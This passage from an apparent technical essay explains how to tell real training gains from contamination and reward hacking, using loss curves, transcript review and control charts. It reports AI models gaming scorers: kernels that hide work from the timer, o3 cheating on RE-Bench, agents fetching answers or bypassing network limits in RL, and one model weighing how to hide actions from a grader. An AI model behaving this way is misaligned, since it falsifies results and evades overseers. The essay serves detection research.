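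Tasks that nobody should be able to solve are a much more sensitive test for contamination than the overall score. OpenAI had software engineers audit 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 often failed, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some tests accepted only one specific way of writing the code, and others checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Suppose an uncontaminated model has a 2% chance of passing each of these 82 tasks by luck. It would pass 1.6 of them on average and 7 or more only about once in 760 evaluations, which is roughly as rare as a point above a three-sigma limit. Yet on a 500-task benchmark, 7 extra passes add only 1.4 points to the overall score, less than one standard deviation for a model that passes 80% of the tasks. A team that keeps a list of broken tasks could therefore detect contamination far too small to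 show up in the overall score.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, which lowers the pass rate, while others check so little that an incomplete solution can pass, which raises it. OpenAI doesn't calculate how much of the rise came from real improvement.

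Some of the successes probably involved looking up the answer during the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit in which the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Answers found during the test inflate the score in the same way as answers seen in training. A team can block access to the answers and rerun the test, but it can't easily remove answers the model has already learned.

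### Speed-ups that were too good to be true

Looking up answers is one form of reward hacking, and faking a fast program is another. Much of the evidence concerns kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs) and do the heavy arithmetic in AI. Writing kernels is a convenient task for AI systems because a program can score the result automatically by checking its output and timing the run.

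In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and refine kernels. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus. *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a 2025 TechCrunch report, mentions a user who measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out a subtle bug in the code and said Sakana should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave "wildly different results".

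Sakana admitted that its system had found ways around the checks in the evaluation code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* includes the company's apology and its promise to revise the results. Sakana later replaced its original announcement with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduces a benchmark with more varied tests. The original claim was suspicious even without a control chart, because engineers have tuned PyTorch's common operations for years and a hundredfold gain across many of them was implausible. Sakana also already had evidence of a problem in the disagreement between the two runs.

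For kernels, one can often calculate a speed that no program could exceed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used kernel benchmark, works through an example. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. The GPU in the example can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any shorter time must be wrong. Unlike a control limit, this bound requires no assumption about how the measurements vary, and it produces no false alarms as long as the timing is accurate. But it catches only blatant cases. If a kernel really takes 1 millisecond and an exploit makes it appear to take 0.5, the result is still well above the minimum.

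In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with RL to write faster kernels, using the speed-up as the reward. In the first version, 82 of 250 kernels did some of their work where the timer didn't measure it, and the reported overall speed-up was 18-fold. After the team closed this loophole and several others, the final average speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold.

Their revised training includes a check similar to one that a chart for unexpected gains would trigger. When the reward leaps, a second model reads the new code and judges whether it exploits the scoring. For comparison, it receives the three most similar exploits from the team's database of known ones. A separate rule deals with measurement noise. If a kernel seems more than three times as fast as the original, or more than twice as fast as the best so far, the system times it again on another GPU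 of the same type. It accepts the result only if the two timings differ by less than 10%.

The second timing catches a glitch on one machine, but an exploit would produce the same false time on both, so a person or program has to read the code to catch it. Li and colleagues also limit how much any single result can influence training by capping each reward at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. This reduces the damage from an exploit that nobody has found yet, but the model also learns less from a real breakthrough.

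Some of the speedups were real. One task multiplied a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by another matrix. The model's kernel skipped the multiplications by zero and ran 64 times as fast. Judged by size alone, this real speedup is more suspicious than the false average speedup of 18 times. The team also missed an exploit that GitHub users found, in which some kernels postponed the computation until after the clock had stopped.

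### What high scores miss

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, mostly concerns OpenAI's o3. METR's staff read the runs with anomalously high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores. They found reward hacking in three groups of tasks, including one task on which o3 eventually cheated in every run. They then read every run in those three groups and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't raised the score. A chart of scores would miss these failed attempts.

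Many tasks in METR's other collection, HCAST, are pass or fail, so no score on them can be anomalously high. For HCAST, METR had another model read transcripts of what the tested model wrote and did. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of these runs, compared with about 30% on RE-Bench. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench.

Both methods had a very high rate of false positives, and METR used them only to decide which runs a person should read. METR also tried both on the same set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. The search for high scores found three real cases and the monitoring model found four, including two that both found, for a total of five. If the two methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate of the total would be $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$, which suggests that both missed one more case. The estimate is very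 rough with so few cases, and it is probably too low, since a subtle exploit that failed would be hard to find with either method.

### Exploits that appear during reinforcement learning

Software repair tasks used in RL come from the history of real projects, so the correct fix already exists in a later version of the code. Whoever prepares the training environment has to remove those later versions so that the model can't copy the fix.

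Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a failure of this step. The official SWE-bench environments hadn't deleted the later versions properly, so a model could look up the fix in both RL training and the final test. In an experiment with Qwen3-32B, the team measured how often this happened by counting telltale commands in its transcripts as training went on. This count is arguably better to chart than the reward. The reward is supposed to rise during training, but a model that isn't using the exploit should rarely need these commands, so the centre line can stay flat and close to zero. However, someone has to know about the exploit before they can count its use.

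According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team had removed the known traces, but late in RL training the model found new ways to fetch the original project from the internet. The team couldn't cut off the network because the model needed it for legitimate work such as installing software, so they blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for downloading. Team members then read transcripts by hand and concluded that the exploits were effectively gone.

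The report plots scores on SWE-bench Verified over the course of training, with and without this block. With the block in place, the model's average number of actions per task still rose from 50 to 130, which the Qwen team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. Real gains in ability also happen suddenly, so a late change in an RL run can be either a real gain or a newly discovered exploit. The team had to read the transcripts to tell which it was.

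The exploit described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview was much rarer. An older model summarised a sample of several hundred thousand RL training transcripts and rated how concerning they were, and researchers reviewed the results. Most notably, they found that the model being trained sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut to the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

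No chart of average reward would have revealed this behaviour, which mattered because of what the model did, not because of its effect on the score. Even if each of those successes had turned a failed task into a passed one, the pass rate would have risen by only 0.01 percentage points. In a batch of 10,000 episodes with a pass rate of about 50%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 0.5 points, fifty times that rise. Averaging over a million episodes reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 points, which is still five times the rise.

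Other exploits in the same system card would be easier to detect from scores. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that part of the card, lists two from tests of the model's ability to do AI research. In one, the model moved the real work outside the timed part of the program, much as the CUDA-L1 kernels had. In the other, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. This second exploit is contamination that the model caused, and testing on new data would expose it.

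Reading transcripts can also miss reward hacking. Rogero cites a benchmark in which only 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also used tools that examine a model's internal computations. In a few training episodes, these indicated that Claude Mythos Preview was considering how a grader would score its work, and in one case how to hide certain actions from the grader, with no trace of the grader in its written reasoning. A reviewer therefore needs to check the model's actions and code as well as its stated reasons.

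Transcripts may also become less informative if a team penalises the model whenever a monitor catches it. METR warns that the model then gains only from exploits the monitor can't detect, and suggests fixing the scoring program instead. Later in 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour, but that reducing reward hacking in RL gets harder as models advance.

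Another option is to score the work on tasks that the model can't access. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for thousands of attempts by AI systems to improve code, including GPU kernels, and compares the results with the score that the systems could see. If only the visible score improves, the gain isn't real. This comparison works even when the exploit leaves no readable trace. It can fail if the hidden tasks have the same loophole as the visible ones, because the exploit then raises both scores.

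### Telling the causes apart

A real gain in ability should also appear on a fresh benchmark with newly written tasks and a scoring program checked for loopholes. The model must generate its own answers on this benchmark. If the program instead feeds in ready-made answers and compares their probabilities, a leak of later tokens can inflate that score too. Gains from each false cause fail at least one of the tests in the table below. Howard and Whitaker measured the losses in the first row, and Wang and colleagues measured the drop in training loss from leaked tokens. Many of the other entries are inferred from how the cause works and have less direct evidence.

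| Cause | Training loss | Held-out loss | Fresh benchmark | Reading of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training examples | Falls in steps when examples come round again | Flat or rising | Much less gain than the training loss suggests | Mostly normal; the model may recite training text |
| Accidental training on held-out data | Little change | Falls suddenly after an evaluation | No matching gain | Normal |
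| Leak of later tokens | Falls, sometimes abruptly | Also falls, if the program processes the text in the same way | No gain, or worse results | Writing is worse than the loss suggests |
| Test questions in the training data | Little change, since they are a tiny share of the text | Little change, unless the held-out text has leaked too | Score returns to the expected level | Details that the question doesn't contain, such as names from the official answer |
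| Reward hacking | Uninformative, since RL raises the reward instead | Little change | No gain, unless the same loophole exists there | Actions aimed at the scorer or at finding answers, sometimes with no stated reason |

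## Genuine sudden gains in ability during training

Some sudden gains are real. A model can make no progress on a skill for thousands of steps and then acquire it within a short window, with no bug, leak or loophole behind the jump. Whether a control chart would flag such a gain depends heavily on the metric it tracks, because some of the best-documented cases barely changed the overall loss.

### Induction heads

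Olsson and colleagues described the best-known case in 2022. Transformers contain attention heads, components that let the model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the head raises the probability that C comes next. Once a story has mentioned Harriet Plimpton, the model can predict the surname when "Harriet" appears again, even if the name was never in its training data.

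This normally takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the token before it, so C is marked as following B. When B appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds the token marked as following B and copies it.

Early checkpoints based their predictions on token frequencies and got no benefit from repetition, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms. Induction heads then formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part, which is called in-context learning.

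The overall loss showed only a small bump, but Olsson's team saw a clear, abrupt change when they subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. General competence lowers both losses and mostly cancels out, so the difference measures how much the model gains from 450 more tokens of context.

The bump might not have crossed a limit on a chart of overall loss, because it came early in training, when the loss falls quickly and a team without previous runs has no precise expected curve. In later runs of the same design, the team could include the bump in the expected curve, and a run without it would then be unexpected.

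A new design can move the bump, though. Olsson's team changed the attention calculation so that a single layer could do both steps. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. The deeper models would look unexpectedly good against the old expected curve until that curve reached its own transition. The experiment is also better evidence about what causes the transition than removing an induction head from a finished model, which shows only that the model relies on that head.

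In later controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues review, many attention heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their contributions added up to a sharp transition. So a team that inspects individual heads after an alarm may find only gradual change even though the sudden gain is real.

### Grokking

Also in 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small models could start to generalise long after they had fitted their training data. One of the tasks was modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The models soon answered nearly all the training problems correctly but did little better than chance on held-out problems. After much more training, accuracy on the held-out problems rose sharply. The researchers called this grokking.

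A chart of training loss would not have shown the change, because training loss was already very low. Held-out loss fell steeply, so a chart of it would have signalled. The team would then have had to rule out accidental training on the held-out data, which looks similar on a chart. Testing the model on fresh problems would settle the question, and arithmetic problems are very easy to write.

Nanda and colleagues later worked out the algorithm that a grokked network had learned. It represents numbers as angles and combines them with trigonometric identities such as

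$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b.$$

Angles start again after a full turn, as modular sums do. Once the researchers understood the finished algorithm, they could define progress measures, which are numbers computed from a model's internals that track a mechanism as it forms. They applied these to earlier checkpoints and found that the general algorithm had grown gradually during the plateau. Accuracy rose when the algorithm was complete, and training then removed the parts of the network that had memorised answers.

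The leading explanation relies on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the parameters. Memorising more training problems takes larger parameters, but the general algorithm doesn't need larger parameters to handle more problems, so with enough problems weight decay favours the general algorithm. If this is right, a grokked network should lose its ability when trained further on a much smaller dataset, and some networks should generalise late but only partially. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

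Nearly all clear examples of grokking come from small, closed problems. Barez and colleagues note that general-purpose language models have behaved in conceptually similar ways. They add that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining, which differs in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

A genuine gain may not last. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Long after the network had grokked, its test accuracy collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. Other proposed progress measures didn't detect the collapse, but a simple chart of test accuracy would have. A team that has confirmed that a jump is real should keep plotting the metric that revealed it.

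### Grammar in masked language models

A masked language model learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In 2023, Angelica Chen and colleagues found that some attention heads in such models began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, during a sharp drop in loss. Scores on a grammar benchmark improved only afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern, grammatical ability developed later.

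In this case a chart of the overall loss would have worked well, because the drop was easy to see and would have triggered an alarm before the benchmark gain. With other abilities, the loss shows no such early drop. In a study of how models learn facts, the attention circuits that recall those facts formed during a plateau, before performance improved rapidly, so any early warning would have had to come from the model's internals.

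The right response to such an alarm is to test a saved checkpoint and leave the run's settings alone. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) cites evidence that adding noisy data or changing the optimiser (the rule that sets each parameter adjustment) during a transition can significantly reduce the model's later performance. A change that would be harmless at another time could therefore spoil a genuine gain.

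### Jumps that come from the metric

Some apparent jumps in ability happen because the metric gives no credit for partial success. Schaeffer and colleagues argued this in 2023, in response to reports that certain abilities were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. The same reasoning applies to successive checkpoints of one training run.

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$. As per-token accuracy rises in equal steps from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the exact-match score rises from about 1% to 4%, 12%, 36% and 100%. One more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.03 points to the exact-match score at 0.70, but more than 8 points at 0.95.

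A team that extended the exact-match curve in a straight line would get an alarm with no special cause, since training had continued exactly as before. The team could avoid this by predicting per-token accuracy instead and converting the prediction to an exact-match score. Token errors aren't independent, so the team would need to check the conversion against earlier checkpoints.

The rise in exact-match success is still real. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a model that went from 12% to 36% would be three times as likely to produce a working one. Schaeffer's argument is about whether something abrupt happened inside the model, not whether its usefulness changed.

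The argument also explains only some of the reported jumps. Barez and colleagues cite later studies that found sharp transitions within single training runs in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations. The 2022 results on induction heads and grokking are also hard to dismiss as metric artefacts, because the in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, and held-out loss itself drops when a model groks. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

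*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) provides weaker evidence. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked word length, vocabulary and the numbers of correct and incorrect words in its output. These measures changed together at a distinct point that wasn't apparent in the loss curves. They plotted training steps on a linear axis, since a logarithmic one compresses late training and can make slow progress look sudden. However, a word counts as correct only if all its characters fit. If per-character accuracy rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the share of correct five-letter words would rise from 33% to 59%, so at least part of the transition could come from the metric.

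### Different random seeds

A run's random seed determines its initial parameters and often the order of its data. A jump that appears with only one seed may be an accident of that run. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025), whose results Barez and colleagues summarise, compared runs with different seeds and found that abilities generally emerge at similar stages, although some runs differ substantially.

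Small differences in when a sudden gain occurs can widen a control chart's limits. Suppose the loss always drops abruptly by 0.05 nats, at step 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 500 steps. The expected curve, averaged over many seeds, then falls gradually, although no single run does. Halfway through that fall, half the runs have dropped, so the standard deviation between runs is 0.025 nats from this cause alone. Adding ordinary scatter of 0.01 nats gives about 0.027, which makes the chart's limits nearly three times as wide as elsewhere.

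A team might ignore these differences and build its expected curve from a single earlier run. If a new run's drop then comes 1,000 steps earlier, the new run has a favourable residual of 5 for those 1,000 steps, after which the residual returns to zero. This pattern suggests an early drop rather than extra ability, but the team can't recognise it until the new run passes the step where the old run dropped.

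### Breakthroughs behind a smooth loss curve

Overall loss is an average, so a skill that few tokens require hardly affects it. Suppose 1% of held-out tokens require a skill, and the model abruptly acquires it, lowering their average loss by 1 nat. Overall loss falls by 0.01 nats, a residual of only 1 if the standard deviation is 0.01 nats. A chart of just those tokens would be far more sensitive. If token losses fluctuate independently, averaging over one hundredth as many tokens makes the standard deviation ten times as large, or 0.1 nats, so the same gain gives a residual of 10.

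Theory gives a reason to expect many separate jumps. In a simple model of a two-layer linear network, the strength $a$ of each learned pattern grows towards its final value $s$ according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $a$, which starts close to zero. With $s = 1$ and a starting strength of one millionth, the pattern takes 5.8 time units to reach 10% of its final strength but 2.2 more to reach 90%. Patterns with a larger $s$ are learned earlier. When many patterns are learned at different times, their steps add up to a smooth curve.

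Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to find these hidden steps. It splits changes in loss by example and by direction (a particular combination of parameter changes). Splitting by direction is useful because one example may require several skills that the model learns at different times.

The method first collects the directions in which the loss curves most strongly at a series of checkpoints. It drops those along which the average loss doesn't fall over the run, since they mostly reflect oscillation. For example $x$ and direction $b$, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

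$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

plus a correction for curvature. Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at checkpoint $t$. The first factor is the slope of that example's loss along $b$, and the second is the distance that training moved the parameters along $b$. With a slope of −2 and a movement of 0.05, the loss on that example falls by 0.1. Adding up these changes gives a curve for each example and direction, and a clustering program then groups examples with similar curves.

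The researchers tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. They measured the losses on 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. When they clustered the tokens by ordinary loss curves, the clusters matched the position of each digit but not the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column. At best, 51% of the tokens in a cluster involved a carry. A column receives a carry in roughly half of all sums of random digits, so these clusters were almost no help in identifying carries. POLCA produced a cluster in which 97% of the tokens involved a carry.

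About 36% of POLCA's clusters also had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the clusters based on ordinary loss. But the test places each breakthrough where the curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point, so some of these changes may have been gradual.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained places where "to" or "from" follows a sentence's first clause. Loss sometimes rose for one group of tokens while it fell for another. In one case, it fell for phrases that rename the noun before them (as in "Paris, the capital of France") and rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. Opposite changes in loss partly cancel in the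 average, so overall loss can hide a change even when it affects many tokens.

POLCA isn't a practical alarm for large runs yet. Finding the directions takes a lot of compute, and the method needs far more frequent checkpoints than may be feasible in a large run. The experiments also built the set of directions from checkpoints across the whole run, so the results explain breakthroughs only after the run is over.

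### Early warnings from losses that move together

Hennick and Corlouer's *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* proposes a statistic that takes less compute and could be tracked during training. It measures how the losses on individual examples vary together. A new skill should lower the loss on many examples at once, so their losses may start to fluctuate together before the average falls.

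The team chooses a probe set of examples. At regular intervals, it computes the loss on each example without updating the model, and it keeps the most recent measurements in a sliding window. From these it calculates a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of losses varied together. Each eigenvalue of the matrix measures the strength of a separate pattern in which the losses move together.

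Hennick and Corlouer call the variance of these eigenvalues the spectral heat capacity and treat a rise in it as the warning. They also track the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. It is roughly the number of patterns that matter. Take four probe examples whose losses each have a variance of 1. If they fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues are 1, so their variance is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the losses move in perfect lockstep, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 3 and a participation ratio of 1. The result is the same if two of the losses rise whenever the other two fall by the same amount, even though the average loss then stays perfectly flat.

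The theoretical case for an early warning comes from physics. Near a stable state, a restoring force pushes the system back after a disturbance. If the force halves, the system takes twice as long to recover and its fluctuations have twice the variance. In a second-order, or continuous, transition, the restoring force fades to zero, so fluctuations grow before the transition. Hennick and Corlouer prove that the spectral heat capacity gives early warning of this type of transition.

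A first-order, or discontinuous, transition may give no warning. The system jumps from one stable state to another, and the force restoring it to the first state can stay strong until the jump. When it does, no statistic based on growing fluctuations can predict the jump. Sometimes a small piece of the new structure forms first and then spreads. A sensitive statistic may detect that piece, possibly well before the average loss changes, but the transition has already begun by then.

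Hennick and Corlouer tested their statistics on deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The method worked with almost no tuning. However, the researchers already knew that a transition would occur and could compare the signal with the transition's known position. These tests don't show how often the statistic would rise in an ordinary run with no transition, a rate needed to set a control limit.

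False alarms could have several causes. If the model is gradually learning a shared skill, all the losses fall steadily together, and the largest eigenvalue grows without any abrupt change. If every loss fluctuates with twice the variance, perhaps because the learning rate went up, the spectral heat capacity quadruples unless the eigenvalues are exactly equal. With 100 probe examples but only 20 measurements in the window, at most 19 eigenvalues can be above zero, so the eigenvalues will be unequal even if the losses are independent.

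Missed alarms depend mainly on the probe set. If none of its examples require the new skill, learning that skill won't change the statistic. A small random sample may be enough for modular addition, but a general-purpose model can learn thousands of skills, and the team would have to guess which ones to test.

Researchers have proposed other internal signals with similar aims. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tests one on an image model whose training was deliberately changed. After 25 batches, the signal was 6.98 on a logarithmic scale in the altered run and 6.48 in the healthy run. The losses differed by 0.06, which was within the noise. The altered run later did better on a measure of how well the model groups images, even though its early loss was slightly worse. An early signal can therefore detect a change without showing whether it is harmful. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) applies a rolling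 window to the parameter updates instead of the losses.

Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all early-warning evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually study a mechanism after it has formed, design a measure for it and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. For a convincing test, they would fix the statistic, probe set and alarm limit before the run, then count both the transitions detected and the false alarms.

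### Choosing a statistic

Held-out loss is the best starting point for detecting changes that affect much of the text, as learning grammar did, because it takes little compute to measure and the team doesn't have to guess which skill will appear. Detecting a grokking-like change requires held-out data from the specific task, since a few arithmetic problems would barely affect an average over web text. Improvements in the use of context show up much more clearly in the difference between losses at late and early positions than in either loss alone. On tasks with all-or-nothing scoring, the team should record the probability of the correct answer alongside the pass rate. If the pass rate jumps while the probability follows its expected curve, the scoring rule probably caused the jump.

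To track narrow skills, a team needs separate charts for groups of examples, such as arithmetic with carries or code in a particular language. Each extra chart adds false alarms, so the team could use POLCA on a small run to find groups that improve abruptly, then chart only those groups in the large run.

The covariance statistic is the only one of these measures designed to rise before a continuous transition, and it takes little more computation than the probe losses. For now, it would be sensible to record it without acting on it until there have been enough uneventful runs to show how much it normally varies. For discontinuous transitions, the realistic aim is to detect the gain soon after it begins by measuring the affected skill frequently.

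## Detection speed and false alarms in three control charts

Once a team has an expected curve and a statistic to chart, it has to decide how surprising a result must be before someone investigates. Some charts detect small gains much sooner than others without producing more false alarms.

Let $g(t)$ be the favourable residual at point $t$, which may be a checkpoint or a training step. We assume for now that these residuals are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation, which is enough to show how the charts differ. In real runs, residuals are often correlated, which usually makes false alarms more frequent, and teams have to estimate the standard deviation.

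### The algorithms

All three charts below are one-sided, so they signal only when results are better than expected.

The Shewhart chart signals when $g(t) > 3$. It uses only the latest point, so ten results in a row at 2.5 would not cause a signal.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence from successive points. It starts at $C(0) = 0$, updates

$$C(t) = \max\big(0,\; C(t-1) + g(t) - k\big),$$

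and signals when $C(t) > h$. A plain running total of the residuals would wander further and further from zero even if nothing had changed, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains. Subtracting $k$ at every point pulls the total back down. Resetting it to zero whenever it would become negative means that a long stretch of poor results can't hide a later gain. The usual choice for $k$ is half the gain that the team most wants to detect, and $h$ then determines how often false alarms occur.

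The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart starts at $z(0) = 0$ and updates

$$z(t) = w\,g(t) + (1-w)\,z(t-1).$$

With $w = 0.2$, the newest residual has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. After many points, the variance $v$ of this average approaches the solution of $v = w^2 + (1-w)^2 v$, which is $v = w/(2-w)$. For $w = 0.2$, the variance is 1/9 and the standard deviation is 1/3. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, sets the limit at 2.938 standard deviations, so the chart signals when $z(t)$ exceeds about 0.98.

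### Detecting a gain of one standard deviation

Suppose the expected held-out loss is 2.310 and the residual standard deviation is 0.004. Something then lowers the average loss by 0.004, to 2.306, and the gain lasts. Nobody would notice such a small gain by eye, but a model could produce it by making slight use of leaked tokens.

In units of loss, the Shewhart chart signals when a single measurement is below 2.298. The CUSUM chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ adds up how far each loss is below 2.308 and signals when the total exceeds 0.020. The table shows ten invented measurements after the gain begins.

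| Point | Loss | $g(t)$ | CUSUM (limit 5) | EWMA (limit 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.304 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.311 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2.301 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.308 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.306 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2.302 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 2.313 | −0.75 | 2.75 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 2.303 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 2.309 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.71 |
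| 10 | 2.300 | 2.50 | 5.75 | 1.07 |

The CUSUM and EWMA charts both signal at point 10. The Shewhart chart doesn't signal, because the best single residual is 2.5. The CUSUM chart also helps the team decide where to look, because the point after its last zero is an estimate of when the gain began, here point 1. The gain is roughly $k$ plus the total divided by the number of points since that zero, or $0.5 + 5.75/10 \approx 1.1$ standard deviations. This estimate tends to be somewhat high, because a chart signals sooner when the noise is favourable.

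The Shewhart chart's average run length (ARL) follows from the normal distribution. While nothing has changed, each point has a 0.135% chance of exceeding 3, so the in-control ARL is $1/0.00135 \approx 741$ points. After the gain, the residuals centre on 1, so a point exceeds 3 if it is more than two standard deviations above the new mean. The chance of this is 2.275%, so detection takes 44 points on average.

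For the CUSUM chart, a rough calculation is enough to see the difference. After the gain the total rises by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ per point on average, so it takes about 10 points to reach 5. Bourazas gives a more accurate approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

The 1.166 allows for the total overshooting its boundaries because it moves in jumps. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the in-control ARL is about 938. Replacing $k$ with $k - \delta$ gives the ARL after a gain of $\delta$ standard deviations, which is 10.3 points for $\delta = 1$. So the CUSUM chart has fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects this gain about four times as fast.

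*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* computes run lengths numerically for two-sided charts. Doubling its in-control run length of 465 for the CUSUM gives 931 for a one-sided chart, close to Siegmund's approximation. The next table adapts the chapter's results to one-sided charts.

| Lasting gain (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 741 | 931 | about 930 |
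| 0.5 | 161 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large gains and better at catching gains that don't last. A single residual of 4 from a timing glitch crosses the Shewhart limit but raises a CUSUM total only from 0 to 3.5. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore support using a Shewhart chart together with a CUSUM or EWMA chart. The combination has more false alarms than either chart alone, with an ARL of a little over 400. Raising the Shewhart limit to 3.5 brings the ARL back above 741, and the Shewhart chart still catches 93% of five-sigma gains at the first point.

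When a team fixes a bug and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, it wants to know quickly if the fix didn't work. Starting the CUSUM total at $h/2$ instead of zero reduces the average time to detect a one-sigma gain from 10.4 points to 6.4. In the textbook chapter's two-sided example, this shortens the in-control ARL only from 465 to 430.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Theory supports the CUSUM chart's advantage in these examples. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proposed judging a chart by its worst-case delay, which is the longest average wait for a signal across every point at which a change could begin and every possible history before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes how he compared all procedures whose in-control ARL is at least some required value. He proved that as this value grows, the CUSUM chart's worst-case delay approaches the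 shortest that any procedure can achieve. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains. His result holds for any required ARL, however short.

Both results assume independent data with known distributions before and after the change. In practice the team rarely knows how large the gain will be, and a chart with $k = 0.5$ is optimal only for a gain of one standard deviation. Bourazas points out that a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM chart with $k = 3$ and $h = 0$. It is therefore optimal for a gain of six standard deviations, which helps explain why it detects small gains so slowly.

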